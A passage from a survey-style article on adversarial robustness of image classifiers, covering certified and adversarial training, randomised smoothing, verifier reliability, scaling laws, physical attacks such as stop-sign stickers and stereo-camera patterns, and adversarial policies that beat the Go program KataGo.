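The hybrids raised certified accuracy by about nine points at 2/255 but by less than one at 8/255. In a second comparison in the same paper, AD-CERT scored 35.60% at 8/255, so the small differences between the first three methods at that perturbation size may not be real.

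SortNet does better at 8/255 because its design prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to any input value. The margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε, so any correct prediction with a margin above 16/255 is certified at 8/255. Checking this takes one pass through the network.

Ladner and colleagues list a network with higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 66.04% and its clean accuracy is 83.54%. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%.

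All these figures may be somewhat optimistic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that people commonly tune certified training on the same test images they use to report results. In the paper's experiments, tuning on separate images always gave worse trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Plain interval training, introduced in 2018, was still among the best methods at 8/255 once properly tuned.

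Checking the trained networks also takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

### Randomised smoothing

Interval and linear bounds have to be computed through every layer, which becomes difficult in large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predicted classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class.

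Suppose the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then change the result of the vote. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The formula holds because moving an image by a distance $d$ moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to this movement separates the winning class from the others. The probability of the winning class then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d=R$.

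With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. This guarantee is much weaker under an ℓ∞ limit, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1.5/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.33, which is outside the radius.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above roughly 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.28. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is about 0.316. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, here at most 0.1%, whereas interval and linear bounds have no sampling error.

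Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it needs large samples. At 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a billion passes through the network. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, a sample of this size can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify. The certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so anyone who uses the system also has to classify many copies for each prediction.

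In return, smoothing works on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

A more recent result is less convincing. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add randomness inside the network as well as to the image. They report 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, and 56.7% on CIFAR-10. They say this beats earlier leading defences, but the ImageNet figure is well below the earlier 71%, and their best figure for plain smoothing at that radius is 36.8% rather than the earlier 49%.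 Their proof also requires that the whole network stretch distances by at most a factor of 2. They argue that each block meets this condition and that a stack of blocks does too, but two blocks that each double a distance can together multiply it by 4.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one perturbation set and one network. The proof for the two-unit network at ε = 0.8 does not cover ε = 0.85, where the lowest margin is −0.05. Retraining a network, or rounding its weights to save memory, produces a different network that needs a new proof. A verifier can prove that small changes to a new photograph won't alter the prediction, but it can't prove that the prediction is right.

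A proof also depends on the arithmetic it assumes. Most verifiers model the network in exact real numbers, but computers round at every step. At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, and so break the property on one machine but not another. The 2026 rules therefore specify the software that recomputes each output. A counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if the recomputed output breaks the property. A counterexample whose output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property still earns points but doesn't count against a proof. Some tools, including PyRAT, can account for rounding in their bounds.

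The program that produces a proof can also have bugs. In 2025, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in other tools' counterexamples, they counted 19 of these proofs as wrong.

False proofs are harder to notice when nobody has a counterexample. In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed every image that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts, so the competition was unlikely to catch a false proof. ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten penalised answers elsewhere in the regular track, so its perfect vision-transformer score needs an independent check. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require every verifier to output its proofs.

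## How much robustness adversarial training has achieved, and what it costs

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best known attacks leave one adversarially trained network with 73.71% accuracy, far above the certified figures. This is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, but later attacks have rarely lowered figures of this kind. On RobustBench, another attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond AutoAttack's result for only five CIFAR-10 entries. All five either add something to a plain adversarially trained network or replace adversarial training with another method.

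### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the main steps in RobustBench's record for CIFAR-10, as it stood in April 2026. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

| Year | Training | WideResNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, at 7.9/255 | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
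| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Several pairs of entries differ mainly in one respect, so we can estimate what each change contributed. With 100 million synthetic images, a small ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 66.10%. Extra photographs made an even larger difference, raising a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87% in 2020.

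The synthetic images come from diffusion models, and their quality matters as well as their number. Between 2021 and 2023, a network of the same size improved by 4.6 points with half as many images from a better generator, although other details of the training may also have changed.

Changes to the network's design or the training loss have usually brought smaller gains than training with synthetic images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. The module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%, whereas a network of similar size trained with synthetic images reached 58.50%.

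At least one published result is higher than the leaderboard's best. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for a large vision transformer trained with TRADES. The network was trained for five times as long as in the paper's standard run, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.17% to 74.97%.

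They also varied the share of synthetic images in the training of a smaller transformer. The robust accuracy here is under 40-step PGD.

| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained only on synthetic images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of synthetic and real CIFAR-10 images. But the generator had been trained on the real images, so the benchmark's data still shaped the network's training. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether synthetic images that closely resemble the test images inflate leaderboard scores.

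### ImageNet

ImageNet evaluations usually allow changes of only 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so robust accuracy on the two datasets isn't comparable. The highest ImageNet robust accuracy listed in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is 59.68%, but two papers outside the list report higher figures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%.

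Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. They reduced the computation by training first on shrunken images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with three PGD steps. In a smaller test, the final robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one attack step or three. So most of the training can use a very weak attack if a stronger one follows.

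Their experiments also separate the effect of more varied images from the effect of longer training. When they added a dataset with about ten times as many images but kept the number of examples used in training fixed, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. Training for longer on the larger collection raised it to 58.3%. Wang and colleagues had found that longer training on the original images brought diminishing gains.

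### Robust overfitting

Data matters so much partly because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, by contrast, a network can keep improving on new images even after it fits its training images perfectly.

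*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports typical results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network's robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack peaked at 52.79% and fell to 44.44% by the end of training. Adversarial weight perturbation raised the accuracy at the end of training to 54.73%.

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting happens even when training uses a strong attack. The network becomes robust, but mainly around its training images.

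The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. Rice and colleagues report that early stopping matches almost all the gains of the newer training methods they examined, and that no other single remedy does significantly better. The leaderboard is consistent with this. Their early-stopped PGD network has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, slightly above the 53.08% for TRADES, although their network is twice as wide.

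More training data reduces the overfitting itself. Two hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take as many updates as a single pass through ten million synthetic images. In that single pass the network sees each image only once, so it gains little by memorising perturbed versions of particular images. Wu, Song and colleagues trained their vision transformers without early stopping and tested the last saved version.

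### Why robust learning can need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. They used a simple model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, where each input value is the label times a fixed number, plus random noise.

Suppose each input has 3,072 values, and each value averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3. A learner that sees one labelled example can use its values as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over thousands of values, and the classifier gets nearly every new input right.

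An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 does damage in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise in the weights makes this sum, and therefore the damage, about two and a half times as large as it would be without noise, so accuracy under attack is only about 6%. If the learner averages ten examples, most of the noise disappears and accuracy under attack is almost 100%.

Schmidt and colleagues show that this problem affects every learning method, not just averaging. When the noise is about as large as ordinary learning from one example can tolerate, robust learning at a fixed ε needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

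The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a data model in which each input value is either +1 or −1. There, a classifier that first applies a threshold to each value can learn robustly from very few examples. This may partly explain why MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white pixels, is so much easier than CIFAR-10.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

If more data and larger networks help, we can ask how far they could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They used seven sets of images of different quality. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula for the loss is

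$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but $E$ remains however large both become. With imperfect images, $E$ is larger and extra data helps less.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much computation calls for roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images. With poor images, more of the computation should go into a larger network.

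By this standard, the previous record-holding network, with 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and reached 71.59%. The 73.71% record took more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

The laws predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ operations, about a billion times the computation used to set the record. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024.

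That prediction extrapolates a long way from one family of networks, one training method and one dataset. Another design could scale better, and the vision transformer that reached 74.97% is some evidence that it might. The levelling-off is also less certain than the slow growth before it, because all the experiments were far from the ceiling. But three ways of fitting the data gave similar results, and scale alone seems unlikely to solve the problem soon.

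### Images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. There were 2,629 of them out of 10,000 test images, including those the network had misclassified before the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified them all and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

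The people got about 64% of the altered images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. Every person did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the originals. If we assume that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images failed this test. In 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to show any clear object.

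Some photographs have images within 8/255 of them whose true content is different. The worst-case loss still uses the original label for those images, which is now wrong, so a network that agrees with people is counted as making an error. Such changes are easier in CIFAR-10 because its images are small, and a few dozen pixels may be all that distinguishes a deer from a horse.

Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network's score could only rise, because people examined only images it had misclassified. They still recognise most of those images, so changed content explains only about a quarter of the network's errors.

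The study is small, and its subjects knew the purpose of the research. The 90.46% also comes from perturbations designed to fool a network, so it is not a worst case for people. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figure is close to the ceiling in their scaling laws. The agreement is suggestive, but attacking a stronger network could produce a different human figure.

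### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some of this loss can be unavoidable, however much data there is. Their argument uses an artificial task with two kinds of evidence about a label $y$, which is +1 or −1:

- One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
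- Many weak inputs each have an average of $\eta y$, where η is small, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With η = 0.05, a classifier that adds up 3,600 weak inputs is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can shift the mean of each weak input from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.1 can't reverse that input's sign.

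No classifier can have both advantages. Consider an input where the strong evidence points to +1 and the weak evidence to −1. In unaltered data, this usually means that the label is −1 and the strong input is wrong, which happens for 5% of the examples with that label. Under attack, it usually means that the label is +1 and the attacker has reversed the weak inputs, which happens for 95% of the examples with the other label. The two cases look identical, so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong. In general, if its error on unaltered data is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

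$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof requires that the robust evidence is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can reverse all the other evidence. Natural images may not meet these conditions, since people recognise them almost perfectly and small perturbations seldom confuse people. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made this objection precise in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, or about 54/255. Two neighbourhoods of radius 8/255 overlap only if their centres are within 16/255 of each other, so no image is within 8/255 of training images from two different classes.

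When classes are separated like this, a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images must exist, such as one that gives each input the label of the nearest training image. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from training methods that do not make networks smooth enough around the data, or that generalise poorly to new images.

But the existence of such a classifier doesn't mean that anyone can learn a useful one. The nearest-image rule is robust around its training images but misclassifies most new CIFAR-10 photographs. The measured distances also apply only to photographs in the dataset. The human study found altered images within 8/255 of the originals that people assign to another class, so the classes as people see them are closer together than the photographs in the dataset are.

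The experiments with synthetic images support Yang and colleagues' view of much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised the share of synthetic images from zero to 90% in tests on vision transformers, clean and robust accuracy each rose by 17 points, which could not happen if the trade-off were fixed. They also varied β, the weight that TRADES gives to stable predictions. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%, so with this much data a stronger emphasis on robustness no longer made the network more robust.

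### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design and then against the best ordinary network.

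| Benchmark | Robust networks | Loss against similar design | Loss against best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Comparing robust networks with ordinary ones of similar design better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and often more training data. The comparison is still rough, since for about half the networks Bunzel could not find an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related one. The ordinary networks also weren't trained on the synthetic images that many robust ones used, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller.

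The averages also mix very different defences, as the 98 CIFAR-10 entries include failed ones such as ClusTR and a certified network with only 44.73% accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, so the robust networks make about 13 times as many mistakes on average.

Robust networks lose more accuracy on unperturbed images when the dataset is harder. The ten most robust networks trail the best ordinary one by 13 percentage points on ImageNet and by 21 on CIFAR-100. Someone who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer an ordinary network, especially if other safeguards limit what an attacker can submit.

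### What robust networks gain besides security

Robust networks also respond to patterns that people can see. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed the edges and main parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. The human study provides independent evidence, since some perturbations computed from such gradients produced objects that people recognised. The features that robust networks learn can also be useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, retrained ImageNet networks on twelve other image collections. The robust networks often ended up more accurate than the ordinary ones, despite having been less accurate on ImageNet.

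## Perturbations outside the set used in training

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of perturbations, but an attacker can use others. Robustness within the set often doesn't carry over to larger or different perturbations, and training on too large a set makes a network ignore changes that should affect its output.

### A larger limit or a different norm

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at perturbation limits other than the ones used in training. The MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, was robust up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, say that such a network has very little robustness at ε = 0.4.

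The thresholds in the network's first layer probably explain the sudden drop. If a threshold is 0.35, for example, perturbations limited to 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above it, but a limit of 0.4 allows them to raise every black pixel above it at once. Training at 0.3 doesn't penalize thresholds that only larger perturbations can cross.

The same network's apparent resistance to ℓ2 perturbations came mostly from PGD's failure to find adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to measure quite good accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, where the altered digits can confuse people, but the later search through linear regions fooled the network on nearly every image at a limit of 2.

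A linear example shows why protection against one kind of change can leave a network open to another. Suppose one classifier recognises cats from a single pixel value, which is 0.8 in a cat photograph and must stay above 0.5, so its margin is 0.3. Another averages all 3,072 values and has a margin of 0.02. The table shows how low each attacker can push each margin.

| Classifier | No attack | Every value may change by 8/255 | One value may change freely |
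|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one value | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.50 |
| Averages all values | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Training under the ℓ∞ limit favours the classifier that a single altered value can fool.

Many changes that people hardly notice also fall outside the usual limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is subtle to a person but large in any of these norms. Where black meets white, the shift changes a value by its full range, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. Blurring the picture by replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the row changes the values beside such an edge by 85/255. A slight red tint that raises every red value by 20/255 is two and a half times the limit, so a certificate at 8/255 covers none of these pictures.

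### Training on several sets at once

The obvious remedy is to train on several perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_k$ and minimise the highest loss that any of them allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Training against several perturbation sets requires one attack per set at each update. With three sets and seven steps of PGD for each, the attacks take 21 steps instead of 7, so training takes nearly three times as long. A faster version attacks with one randomly chosen set at each update, which lowers the average of the worst-case losses but may leave the loss for one set high.

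The network also loses evidence it could have used. Neither classifier in the linear example withstands both attackers, so a network that resists both must use other evidence or make more mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which increasing robustness to one kind of small perturbation reduced robustness to another.

An attacker can also combine changes. A network trained on rotated images and on images with small pixel changes may not have been trained on images with both. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against this combination, slightly rotating and shifting each digit before perturbing its pixels. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as ε, the bound on the pixel changes, grew. They had expected this, because at large ε some perturbed digits no longer belong to their original class.

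### When a network ignores changes that matter

If the perturbation set is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a network that is robust over the whole set must still answer "3". Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example: the true class has changed, but the prediction hasn't. For an image $x$ of class $y$, write $O(x)$ for the class that people see. The smallest change that makes people see another class has size

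$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|:\ O(x+\delta)\ \text{is a class other than } y\}.$$

A network that is robust at an ε above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must make a mistake. Choosing a smaller ε avoids this but leaves the network unprotected against larger changes that people would ignore, such as the one-pixel shift. A different measure of distance would remove the conflict if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But anyone with such a measure could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled image, so constructing it is as hard as solving the classification task.

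To find invariance examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits and searched for the closest training image of a different class to each one, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered each digit towards that image as far as the ℓ∞ limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and original digits. The researchers counted the class as changed if at least 70% of these people agreed on a different digit.

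The automated method changed the class of 21% of the digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. Editing by hand changed 26% at ε = 0.3 and 88% at ε = 0.4. The judges all gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The next table covers only the automated examples that changed people's answers, and shows how often each network agreed with the new answer.

| Limit | Ordinary network | Network trained with PGD at 0.3 |
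|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| ε = 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the robust network did much worse in both rows. In a separate comparison of networks trained at limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training limit rose. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance examples at 0.3 and above, so the harm reached beyond the training limit, although robustness hardly extends past it.

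Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its predictions matched people's answers 12% of the time, as they would if they never changed, since people changed their answers on the other 88%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images where that label has become wrong.

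Such a network still does reasonably well on the ordinary test because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, which lets a crude pattern predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST this count helps to identify an 8, and no change of up to 0.4 can move a pure black or white pixel across one half. But people don't recognise an 8 by its amount of ink. Rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

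Few datasets allow networks to become robust at such large limits, which is why Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST. They note, however, that some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at a limit of 32/255, where perturbations can turn one class into another. The later human study found that perturbations changed the class of some images even at 8/255.

### Perturbations that survive a camera

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to alter the object that the camera sees. A perturbation computed for one photograph usually fails here, because the next photograph shows the object from a different angle, at a different distance and in different light. The solution is expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also defeats randomised defences, applied here to simulated views of the object. The search works as follows:

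1. Choose the part of the object to alter, such as a few rectangles on a road sign.
2. Draw random angles, distances and brightness levels, and compute how the altered object would look in each case.
3. Average the gradients from these views and change the pattern in the direction that raises the average loss.
4. Restrict the pattern to colours that a printer can produce, and repeat from step 2.

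Coarse patterns survive averaging by camera pixels better than fine ones do, which is one reason physical attacks are usually easy to see. For example, a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide turns uniform grey when the camera is twice as far away, because each pixel then covers two black and two white squares.

Stickers on a stop sign are the best-known case. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) lists them alongside spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and objects that mislead laser scanners. Gilmer and colleagues say the altered stop signs are far from subtle.

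An attack with a high average loss can still fail from some views. When Evtimov and colleagues tested physical attacks on vision systems, the predictions varied strongly from one video frame to the next, and the attack failed in some frames. They suggest using this inconsistency as a sign of an attack. A car that combines many frames may therefore be harder to fool than a classifier given one photograph.

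Some physical attacks don't need a search at all. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how stripes and checkerboards mislead systems that judge distance with two cameras. Such a system finds the same point in both images and measures how far apart the two positions are. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, their focal length is $f$ pixels and the point shifts by $d$ pixels, its distance is

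$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

With $f=1000$ and $B=0.3$ metres, a car 15 metres away produces a shift of 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 25 pixels and estimate that the car is 12 metres away.

Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared close enough to trigger a response such as automatic braking. The weakness affected both AI models and hand-written algorithms, so it isn't specific to neural networks. A striped fence could cause the same error by accident. The team's remedies recognise repeated patterns or modify the AI models, and the team tested them in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site.

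### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

Researchers carried out all of these physical attacks as demonstrations. In the attacks that Gilmer and colleagues describe as already happening, the attackers have no reason to keep the change small. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, spammers design images from scratch, and malware authors encrypt their programs.

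Gilmer and colleagues argue that most defences against small perturbations are designed for a threat that no real attacker poses. They looked for a convincing case where an attacker must keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. In most real cases the attacker only needs to preserve some content, such as an advertisement, or to avoid looking suspicious. The attacker can usually also choose the starting image, whereas the standard test supplies one at random.

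Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign as their main example. Someone who wants cars to miss it can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less well.

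Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed systems with millions of users and also judged crude attacks more likely than small perturbations and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the code that combined several models' outputs, where a more robust model would not have helped. They found that even attackers with full knowledge seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones can help protect a system.

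The usual reply is that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the small-change rule this way and add that it lets researchers compare methods numerically. They also call the problem largely unsolved, even though it is a toy version of the real one. Robustness to small changes is necessary against an attacker who can make those changes and others, because enlarging the perturbation set can't raise robust accuracy. A network with 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 can't exceed 74% against an attacker who may also crop and rotate the image.

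A network must resist small pixel changes to be secure against attackers who supply the image file, because they can make those changes. An attacker with only a few stickers can't change every pixel by 8/255, so a network could fail the standard test and still be safe from that attacker. Robustness within the limit ε also stops being necessary once ε is large enough to change the image's true class. Small-change robustness is therefore most useful as a controlled test of search and training methods, and it measures security only when a real attacker can make any of the small changes tested.

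### Go: an attack with no limit on size

In the board game Go, an attacker can make any legal move, so there is no limit on the size of a change. The worst case for a program is the opponent that beats it most often. Go programs seem well prepared for such an opponent because they learn by playing against themselves, and idealised forms of this training lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

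Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and then examines possible continuations. Its strength depends on the number of positions it examines per move, called visits. Wang and colleagues trained a second program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

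The first opponent trained by Wang and colleagues won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. After they patched KataGo to prevent this, a newly trained opponent found a better attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. This opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already well above the level of the best human players. It also won 72% of games against the original KataGo at ten million visits. Training this opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

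The opponent loses to human amateurs, but human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternately retrained KataGo and its opponent for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program based on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that most Go programs use. Each defence stopped the original opponent almost completely, but newly trained opponents could still win.

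| Program | New opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Uses a new trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Captures a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last one from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
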